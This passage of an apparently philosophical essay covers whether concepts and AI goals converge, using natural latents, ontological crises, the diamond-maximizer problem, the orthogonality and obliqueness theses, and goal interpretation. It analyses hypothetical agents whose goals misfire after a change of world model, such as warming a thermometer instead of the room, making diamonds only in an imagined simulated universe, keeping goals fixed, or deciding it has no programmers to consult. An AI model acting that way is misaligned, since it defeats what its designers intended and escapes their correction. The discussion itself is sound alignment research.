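*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related disjunction problem, which also arose over whether a word referred to gold alone or to both gold and pyrites. If two networks each have a state that responds to cats and to foxes at dusk, we cannot tell from their perfect agreement whether the states represent both animals or only cats, with occasional errors.

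### Natural latents

Researchers can't test every possible learner by comparing neural networks. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more general claim, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the physical world allows certain simple summaries and that a wide variety of minds will end up using roughly the same ones.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. Imagine that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Alice wants to be sure that she could work out her variable from Bob's, whichever variable he uses. She can be sure if and only if hers meets two conditions:

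- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from either part alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose the two parts are two runs of 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The coin's bias comes close to being a natural latent. Each run will usually contain between 67 and 73 percent heads, so either one reveals the bias fairly accurately. Before you know the bias, seeing 700 heads in the first run makes you expect about 700 in the second. Once you know it, the first run doesn't help you predict the second any better. Whether the first flip landed heads is not a natural latent, because you can't determine it from the second run.

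The theorem also requires Bob's variable to satisfy mediation, meaning it must account for everything the two runs have in common. Alice can read her variable off either run, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain it. The two conditions are therefore enough to guarantee that Alice can work out her variable from Bob's. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the complete record of the first run as his variable, which satisfies mediation because someone who has the record learns nothing new from the first run. If Alice can work out her variable from any variable Bob might use, she must be able to work it out from the first run alone, and by the same reasoning from the second run alone.

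If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two parts, each can work out the other's, so they have the same concept under different names. The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider which side of the coin came up more often in the first run, assuming every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen the second run is uncertain about the answer by only 0.058 bits on average, compared with one bit before any flips. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias is uncertain by at most about 0.12 bits.

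Their physical example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any two well-separated regions. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed motion of the molecules in the other.

### What the theorem leaves open

Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents do not always exist. Suppose it rains on half the days in each of two towns, and their weather matches on three days out of four. Knowing the weather in one town still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the other, so there is no informative fact that you could reliably work out whichever town you looked at. Something still has to explain why the towns' weather is related. Alice might explain it by air pressure and Bob by wind direction, and the theorem would not guarantee that either could translate the other's variable.

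The natural abstraction hypothesis is therefore partly a claim about how often the world resembles the coin rather than the weather. It is also a claim about minds, since a mind could predict well using more complicated variables. Wentworth and Lorell expect many minds to use natural latents because these are the smallest variables that account for everything the parts share, which would suit a mind with limited capacity. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

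The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide what they observe into the same two parts. It therefore supports a conditional version of the single-target premise: where a natural latent exists, people who agree about the evidence and how to divide it have one concept available that each can recover from the other's explanation.

### Words as names for clusters

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to communicate can look for natural latents and use words for them. This could explain how a child learns "cow" from one or two examples. Suppose the child notices ten yes-or-no features of animals. These features have 1,024 possible combinations, and "cow" could apply to any set of these combinations. If each example settles whether "cow" applies to one combination, a child with no other expectations would need 1,024 examples. But if she has already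 sorted the animals she sees into twenty clusters, she can learn from a single example which cluster is called "cow".

Two children will form nearly the same clusters if the clusters satisfy two conditions. Within the cow cluster, the length of an animal's horns should tell you little about the sound it makes. You should also be able to recognise a cow even if one feature is hidden. On this account, "cow" means the same for both children because it names a cluster that each found before learning the word.

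The account works better for cows than for colours, which shade into one another. It also assumes that both children notice the same features, and they may do so partly because adults have taught them what to pay attention to. If so, some of their agreement comes from language.

It does not support Putnam's view of "water" either. H₂O and XYZ would have fallen into the same cluster in 1750, so Putnam needs something beyond the cluster to explain why "water" did not refer to XYZ.

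### Temperature, scale and the observer

Critics of natural abstractions doubt that even the physics of gases provides categories that don't depend on an observer. Deriving the theory of heat from the motion of molecules requires choosing which differences between molecules to ignore. Suppose someone removes a partition between ordinary hydrogen and deuterium at the same temperature and pressure. An observer who can't tell the gases apart sees no change, while one who can tell them apart sees them mix and could have used the mixing to drive a machine. The derivation also requires an assumption about the early universe to explain why gases mix but don't separate again.

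A defender of the theorem can reply that the two observers have different evidence. The theorem covers only people who make the same predictions about the same observations, and both observers would still agree on the temperature. This is a good defence, but it makes the best categories depend on what an observer can measure.

Another objection is that physics has different categories at different scales, and the theories do not always fit together exactly. In the theory of heat, water boils at a perfectly sharp temperature, but in the theory of molecules, a change that sharp occurs only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many molecules. The defender can answer that nobody could detect the difference in a kettle, and that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem tolerates small errors.

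The choice of scale matters more when it changes which variable is useful. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a system in which some quantity stays constant over a given period while everything else becomes scrambled. The heat in a flask of hot tea is such a quantity over a minute, but not over a week, because the tea cools to room temperature. Both descriptions are correct, and a mind could use both. But each scale then has a separate target, and the meaning of a word such as "hot" could converge on any of them.

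### Do the instruments explain the agreement?

Networks learn about the world through devices that people built for their own purposes. An ordinary colour camera records three bands of light because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. Huh and colleagues found that networks learning from photographs and from text arrange colours much as people do, but the cameras may explain part of that agreement.

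One reply comes from astronomy, where telescopes record light that human eyes can't see. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) argues that a common description must exist, because astronomers have combined observations of the same galaxies from different instruments into one physical account.

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested whether networks find that description. They gave 36 networks observations of the same galaxies from different surveys. In all 139 comparisons, the networks' results for neighbouring galaxies matched more than chance would predict, but larger networks' results did not match more closely. They then trained simple predictors of redshift, which measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. They scored the predictors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing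 the average. Within a survey, the mean score was 0.50. When they applied a predictor from one survey to another, every score was negative, with a median of −1.43.

This was a strict test because the researchers did not adjust the predictors to the new survey. If you turn a map upside down, every town keeps the same neighbours, but the rule "higher on the page means further north" stops working. The networks might likewise have the same categories in a different orientation. When Duraphe and colleagues removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, most of the agreement about neighbours remained. Much of what the networks shared was therefore something other than those three properties.

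*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, which provide evidence from a scale far below human experience. Some models used chemical formulas written as text, while others used the positions of atoms in space. The two kinds' representations were similar to a significant extent. Among models of materials, the better a model predicted energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model.

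However, nearly all the materials models produced similar representations containing little information when tested on molecules unlike those in their training data. Models can therefore agree closely because they are missing the same information. Training data also influenced the representations more than the models' design did. Much of that data came from simulations, so the models may have been converging partly on the physical theories behind those simulations.

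### The shared-data explanation

The simplest rival explanation is that networks agree because they learn from the same material. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that GPT, Llama, PaLM and other language models all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Similar design could also make them agree. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training than after (CKA similarity scores of 0.864 before and 0.612 after). It attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and the statistics of language.

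*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the opposite result for untrained networks, whose similarity was close to zero. The two papers used different measures. The high score for untrained networks was measured with CKA, which Gröger and colleagues found can be high for unrelated networks, so that score is weak evidence that design explains the agreement.

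The paper also points out that vision and language networks learn from different kinds of data. But people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, often for the same web page. A photograph and a written report of a wedding can agree because both reflect the same human interests. The paper acknowledges that separating the influence of shared data from that of a shared world remains an open problem.

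Other defenders compare networks with brains, which do not learn from web pages. *Representing Beauty* (2025) cites evidence that networks and human brains arrive at similar representations. Human brains are an imperfect comparison, because people produced the networks' data. Monkeys did not produce that data, and Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which human and macaque brains responded with similar patterns to 92 pictures of objects. Macaques don't use human language, so it can't explain why their brains responded as ours did.

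But macaques have eyes much like ours, and our shared ancestors lived among objects of about the same size as those around us now. Ramidi and Scharp accept that different networks share a structure, but argue that it may reflect conditions on Earth rather than a fundamental level of reality. A learner with other senses, working at another scale, would be a better test. The models of molecules come closest so far, but their representations matched in an informative way only for materials like those in their training data.

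## "Diamond" and "cure cancer": goals written in concepts that are later revised

Two networks can end up with different categories because they learned from different data. A single agent can also revise its categories as it learns more about the world. If its goal was written in the old categories, it has to work out what the goal requires in the new ones.

When an agent changes its model of the world, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designer defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but if the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that a goal's description can also match several things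 in the model an agent has learned.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensors, since their readings keep the same form whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this because people usually care about the world, not the readings. An agent whose only goal was a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

### A corridor with an extra square

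De Blanc worked out a method for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one, and tried it on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares.

The method looks for two maps, one from new squares to old ones and one back, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. To predict a step in the new model, the agent translates its square into the old model, takes the step there and translates the result back. De Blanc compares this prediction with the new model's direct prediction. He does the same for what the agent would see, and for predictions in the other direction, and adds up the mismatches. A program searched for the maps with the lowest total by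 making small improvements from random starting points.

The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column adds a goal de Blanc did not consider, which is to stand in the left half of the corridor (the first two old squares).

| New square | Matching old square | Value for "right end" | Value for "left half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
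| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, and the agent goes to the right end. The goal of standing in the left half survives only partly, because the method gives the middle square half the value. The agent now knows the corridor perfectly, but no fact about the corridor determines whether the middle square belongs to the left half.

The translation is also poor in the middle. An agent that steps right from square 3 will certainly reach square 4, but the translated prediction gives square 4 a probability of only 36 percent and the right end 50 percent.

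De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method still shows that a goal can carry over to a new model without becoming a goal about something more fundamental, because it tries to preserve the old model's structure. A different way of measuring the mismatches might give the middle square a different value, and learning more about the corridor would not tell us which measure to use.

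### Which atoms count as diamond

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has an unusually exact physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If designers can't reliably specify this goal, they probably can't specify "human welfare" either.

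The article *ontology identification* imagines designers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, and it counts carbon atoms as one of the basic types. Experiments then reveal effects that come from protons and neutrons. The agent can't conclude that atoms have parts, so it settles on the simplest explanation open to it, which is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer and have no interest in the diamonds around it.

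This agent could predict experiments as well as a physicist, so failed predictions would not correct it. From the designers' point of view, it is mistaken about what its goal applies to.

A more sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. The article calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. The agent would still have to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, so the diamond would have the right structure, but it would be radioactive, and half of its carbon-14 would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

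After the discovery of neutrons, measuring "as much diamond as possible" by weight can also give a different answer from counting atoms. The two measures gave the same ranking when every carbon atom seemed to weigh the same, but a carbon-14 diamond weighs about 17 percent more than an ordinary one with the same number of atoms. An agent that measures diamond by weight would have a reason to add neutrons to its carbon, unlike one that counts atoms.

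An agent told to make water faces a similar choice when it learns about deuterium, because the earlier use of "water" did not settle whether heavy water counts. The agent might keep changing its mind and waste effort converting ordinary water into heavy water and back. It might decide that only one of them is really water, or divide its effort between them in a fixed proportion.

The agent might also stay uncertain and hedge. Suppose it thinks its goal is equally likely to mean only ordinary water or only heavy water, and the value is the square root of the number of tonnes that count, so each extra tonne adds less. If it makes 100 tonnes of one kind, the value is equally likely to be 10 or 0, for an average of 5. If it makes 50 tonnes of each, the value is about 7.1 either way. So it would make a mixture, though if it were sure of either reading, it would make only one kind.

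All these agents would know the same chemistry, but chemists' classification gives them a reason to treat heavy water as water only if they want their goal to follow that classification.

### Whether to keep the goal at all

Some people feel that a discovery in physics has abolished something they valued. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates this with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair because there is "really" no heat. The article recommends that they value the motion as they valued the heat, because the motion *is* the heat. More generally, if X turns out to consist of Y, it recommends that we feel about Y as we felt about X by default.

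This rule is the strongest support in the debate for the last step of the convergence argument, because it directly restates a goal in physical terms. But it is advice, and an agent could reject it. Arbital compares an agent that has stopped caring about warmth with one that cares about the motion of particles. Both have consistent goals, so a confused agent can't decide which of them to become just by wanting to be consistent.

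The rule also requires a single Y for each X. If the species had used one word for the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper, it would find that the word covered two quite different physical processes. Arbital suggests that the species could value both, or that the discovery might change how it felt about one of them. Physics would show that there were two things to choose between, as chemistry did for jade.

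### From openness to a direction

If an agent's goals can change when its model does, they might all change in the same direction. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* bases an argument on how people cope with new worldviews. A person is not a unified pursuer of one goal. The same person considers an upsetting discovery differently when hungry than after a good lunch, and the resulting views compete and merge. The essay suggests that this looseness lets people do science without becoming unable to function, and that an agent with perfectly rigid goals would fail at it.

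That would make any scientific mind open to changes in its values, but only if there is no other way to survive an ontological crisis. De Blanc's corridor agent survives a very small crisis in another way. Openness to change also doesn't determine how the values change. For that, the essay relies on attractors, which it says only *might* exist. Its main candidate is a drive to keep as many options open as possible.

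*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) tries to supply the direction. It accepts that a highly intelligent agent devoted to paperclips could exist, but argues that it probably would not last among competitors. "Paperclip" is a rough category that people made up for bits of bent wire. An agent that understands the world through physics has to keep translating between physics and that category, and the essay argues that this puts it at a disadvantage against agents that value greater intelligence for its own sake.

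Even a small disadvantage could matter. Suppose the rival's resources grow by 10 percent a year, and translation reduces the paperclip agent's growth to 9 percent. After about 760 years, the rival would have a thousand times as much. But the paperclip agent may not have to translate while it grows. It could pursue science and resources exactly as its rival does, and work out what counts as a paperclip when it is ready to make some.

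The essay anticipates this reply and answers that using intelligence as a means does not show that the original goal will survive long reflection and unforeseen changes. That is fair, but the essay does not estimate how large the disadvantage is. It also admits that an agent with a foolish goal might gain control before competition could eliminate it. It says that finding capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology would count against its view.

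Even if the essay is right, it doesn't show that "paperclip" comes to refer to something in physics. In its account, agents with different goals replace the agents that wanted paperclips, much as physicists gave up "caloric" without giving it a new referent. The new agents' goal, greater intelligence, is not a physical kind either.

*beliefs are chosen to serve goals* makes a different argument from selection, which is that an agent can want only what its model can represent. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat but can't want a job. Evolution or training shapes an agent's model and goals together, so they are not independent. This limits which goals simple agents can have, but it doesn't imply that the goals of complex agents come to match the divisions in nature.

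Animals are good evidence on this point, because the physical world has corrected their aims for a very long time. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how natural selection gave them internal substitutes for itself. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that might have killed it. Even with feedback as strong as death, selection produced an aim that was useful enough to keep the animal alive but does not pick out a chemical kind. Bitterness covers many unrelated compounds, including harmless ones, and some poisons are not bitter.

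### Goals that leave something to discover

A third argument applies only to goals that name a property people still have to investigate. Suppose people in 1800 had built a superintelligent agent and given it their own values, and it allowed slavery. Many people today would call this a failure. Some argue that a goal such as "human welfare" differs from "make paperclips" because the people who use it don't yet know everything it requires. An agent told to increase humanity's long-term productivity might at first favour forced labour. After studying people more closely, it might conclude, without changing its goal, that the kind of productivity people wanted depends on their being free.

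This applies the "water" example to goals. If "welfare" has always referred to one property, intelligent agents that pursue welfare have a reason to find out what that property is, and their views may converge. But this argument assumes that there is one such property. Moral Twin Earth casts doubt on that assumption for "good", and "productivity" could mean output per hour, total output or output that benefits the workers. Studying an economy might not reveal to an agent which of these its instructions meant.

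Its supporters propose testing whether more intelligent systems reach the same ethical conclusions without any moral content in their training data. Current language models can't easily provide that evidence. Heylighen notes that they absorb human values from their training text, so agreement among them may only reflect what people have written.

### Physics students and possible agents

Students who take a first course in quantum mechanics learn that the world is very different from what they had supposed, but they don't usually change their taste in music or lose interest in their friends. This counts against the claim that a new ontology must bring new goals. It also counts against the idea that goals come to be about the things physics describes, because a student who wanted a cup of tea before the lecture still wants tea afterwards, not a certain arrangement of quantum fields.

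Some changes of belief do alter people's goals. Someone who stops believing in an all-powerful creator may give up prayer and any plans that depended on it. Whether a goal survives seems to depend on whether the thing the person cared about still exists in the new theory. Quantum physics, for example, explains cups of tea but doesn't eliminate them. Theories can also coexist in one mind. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when choosing the alloy. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that models at different levels do not line up perfectly and may contradict one another.

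A defender of drift can answer that one course is a small step, and that a vastly more intelligent agent would take many larger ones. That may be true, but then the case for drift rests on agents nobody has observed.

The orthogonality thesis is a more general objection to convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis as the claim that an agent's intelligence, high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on which final goal it could have. He allows for exceptions, since a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind might not have room for a complicated goal.

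The thesis concerns *possible* agents. It is not a prediction about how many real agents will want paperclips, or for how long. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states it as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. That is enough to oppose the claim that goals *must* converge, if "must" covers every possible agent. It leaves open whether convergence is likely. The selection essay accepts the thesis in this form and disagrees with most of its defenders mainly about that likelihood.

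Bostrom also argues that agents have a reason to keep their goals fixed. An agent that wants diamonds will expect fewer diamonds if it later wants something else. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) replies that this argument relies on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI may well modify its final goal as it comes to understand the world. According to the commentary *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Totschnig thinks the AI's values would control such changes.

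An ontological crisis makes Bostrom's reason harder to apply. The diamond agent wants to keep its goal, but it first has to know whether counting carbon-14 would keep the goal or change it. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent may rewrite its goal to fit a new ontology, and cites de Blanc.

### Linked without meeting at a point

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, argues that agents' goals tend to change as they become more intelligent, but that agents need not all end up with the same goals. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. She rejects both the view that intelligence and goals are independent, so that becoming more intelligent does not change an agent's goals, and the "diagonal" view that agents converge on the same goals as their intelligence increases.

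One of Taylor's arguments comes from ontological change. A new physics usually changes the old categories rather than just adding detail to them, so carrying a goal over distorts it somewhat, as with the middle square of the corridor. If the more intelligent agent has the newer physics, its goals will differ from those of the less intelligent one. This supports a link between intelligence and goals, but not convergence on the same goals, because there may be several ways to distort the old goal to fit.

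Another argument is that we can't always separate an agent's goals from its beliefs. Suppose Ann thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 8 to her in rain and 4 in sunshine, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. On average, taking it is worth 6 and leaving it 5, so she takes it. Bob thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but he cares half as much as Ann about anything that happens in the rain. For him, taking the umbrella is worth 4 on average and leaving it about 3.3. Bob's averages are always two-thirds of Ann's, so they make the same choice from any set of options.

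If an agent whose goal is to make water starts making only heavy water, we may not be able to tell from its behaviour whether it has changed its goal or changed its mind about what the goal had always meant. The same difficulty arose with "planet" in 2006, when astronomers adopted a definition that excluded Pluto.

Taylor's arguments are informal. Someone could accept them and still think the remaining differences between intelligent agents would be small. Taylor leans that way, and makes a very rough guess that intelligence and values are close to diagonal, but admits it is unclear exactly what the guess measures.

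### Predictions that converge and a goal that doesn't

McFadzean (2025), in *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, argues that no amount of learning can fix what a goal means. The paper is self-published and lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author. It treats a goal as a finite expression, such as a sentence or a piece of code, that has no value until an agent interprets it. The interpretation depends on three things:

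*I*(*G*, *M*w, *M*s)

Here *G* is the goal expression, *M*w is the agent's model of the world and *M*s is its model of itself. *I* gives the value the agent places on a predicted future. If either model changes, *I* may change even if *G* stays the same.

The first lemma holds that different models can predict equally well while dividing the world up differently. McFadzean supports this by arguing that observations alone do not identify a unique set of causes. For example, a falling barometer usually comes before a storm. In one model the barometer causes the storm, in another low air pressure causes both, and the two models could fit the same weather records.

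An agent that can act is in a better position, because it can push the needle down and see that no storm follows. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that can solve a decision task across a large enough range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of what produces its data. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that pursue many goals, but also proves that an agent that looks only one step ahead can act perfectly without learning how its actions change the world. McFadzean's first lemma is therefore weaker for capable agents than for passive observers.

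His argument doesn't need it, though. Two diamond agents could agree on every cause and effect involving carbon-14 and still disagree about whether to count it. Even when both agents can recover the same natural latent, they may disagree about whether the goal refers to it.

McFadzean next claims that for any non-degenerate goal there are two acceptable models on which its value differs. The argument is that a finite expression contains finitely many terms, and that different models will connect these terms with different internal structures. But different structures can give the same value. One agent may represent temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and both can want the room to stay above the freezing point of water. The corridor agent's wish to stand at the right end also kept its value when the model changed. So the proof doesn't establish the claim for every goal, unless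 "non-degenerate" already excludes goals whose value stays the same across models. McFadzean concedes that some goals are stable, such as producing an exact pattern of bits, but calls them trivial.

The most important claim, that an agent's predictions can converge while its interpretation of its goal does not, is right. Suppose an agent halves its prediction error with every revision of its model, but counts carbon-14 as carbon after odd-numbered revisions and excludes it after even-numbered ones. Its error approaches zero, but its interpretation never settles. Reducing the error further would not stop the alternation, because both ways of counting fit the same predictions.

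McFadzean draws two conclusions from this. The weaker one, stated in the theorem, is that intelligence, accuracy, reflection and learning do not *suffice to guarantee* a fixed final goal. The stronger one, stated in the paper's core thesis and the last line of its proof, is that fixed goals are *unstable*. The stronger conclusion does not follow. Nothing guarantees that an unlocked bicycle will stay where it is, but it may stay there for years. To show instability, McFadzean would need to show that agents' interpretations tend to change, and the proof shows only that they could.

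The weaker conclusion is still a serious objection to the convergence argument, which depends on better predictions leading to a settled goal. An externalist can reply that "diamond" might keep referring to the same kind of stuff whatever the agent thinks, as Putnam argued "water" did. McFadzean would count the original samples as an "external anchor", which the theorem allows. But the agent acts on its own interpretation. If it wrongly excludes carbon-14, it won't make carbon-14 diamonds just because its word refers to them.

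### Curing cancer

*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), a non-technical companion to the paper, gives the example of someone who set out in 1950 to "cure cancer". It says that people then regarded cancer as a single disease, researchers later found hundreds, and the meaning of "cure" had to split too. This exaggerates the change, since doctors well before 1950 distinguished leukaemia from breast cancer and treated them differently. But biologists have since divided cancers much more finely, by the genetic and cellular faults that cause them.

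A finer classification can make the goal ambiguous. Suppose 100 patients seem to have one disease, and it turns out to be three, affecting 60, 30 and 10 of them. If one drug would cure the most common disease and another would cure the other two, the first would cure more patients but the second would cure more diseases. Nobody had to specify which of these they were aiming for before the discovery.

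Most people would choose the first drug, because they wanted to cure cancer in order to save lives. That purpose keeps the goal fairly stable when the category breaks up. The goals researchers pursue as *means* do come to follow the new causal categories, because treatments that ignore those categories fail. A drug that blocks one faulty protein, for example, is useless against a cancer with a different fault. But the final goal still concerns patients, and discovering a new mutation gives nobody a reason to care about the mutation for its own sake.

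A defender of convergence could fairly say that it succeeds for the means to a goal. Bostrom makes a compatible point that intelligent agents will routinely change their subgoals in light of new information, and that the reason to preserve goals applies only to final goals.

### Keeping a goal attached to its object

McFadzean proposes limiting how an agent may reinterpret its goal, instead of trying to fix the goal itself. He compares such limits to conservation laws, which restrict how a physical system can change without specifying what state it should reach. But it seems hard to write such a limit without judging meanings. A rule that forbids an agent to reinterpret "diamond" as "glass", but lets it reinterpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons", depends on a judgment about which changes preserve the goal.

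Another proposal treats reference as something an agent has to maintain. When a laptop's battery indicator shows 84 percent, the reading reliably reflects the number the display program received. It reflects the battery's charge only because sensors and software correct for noise, ageing and drift. If that correction stopped, the display would still show a number, but the number would gradually stop matching the charge. On this proposal, an agent acting on its own in a changing world must do similar work for everything its plans depend on. A diamond agent might keep reference samples, test its detectors against them, and check each new theory of carbon against both.

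The kilogram shows how well revising a concept can work, and it is a good case for convergence. From 1889 the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by about 50 millionths of a gram. Metrologists wanted a unit that would not drift, so in 2019 they redefined the kilogram in terms of the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics. They chose the constant's value so that the new kilogram matched the old one as closely as they could measure.

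Maintaining a word doesn't always bring its meaning closer to physical reality, though. Jewellers can maintain "jade" as a word for two minerals, and registrars can maintain "marriage" with a book of signatures. What counts as a fault depends on what the system is supposed to track, which the battery indicator's designers had already decided.

An agent that is unsure what it should track could ask its programmers, but the article about the diamond agent points out that it would need a definition of "programmer" to do so. If that definition also describes people as made of indivisible carbon atoms, the agent may conclude that it has no programmers to ask.
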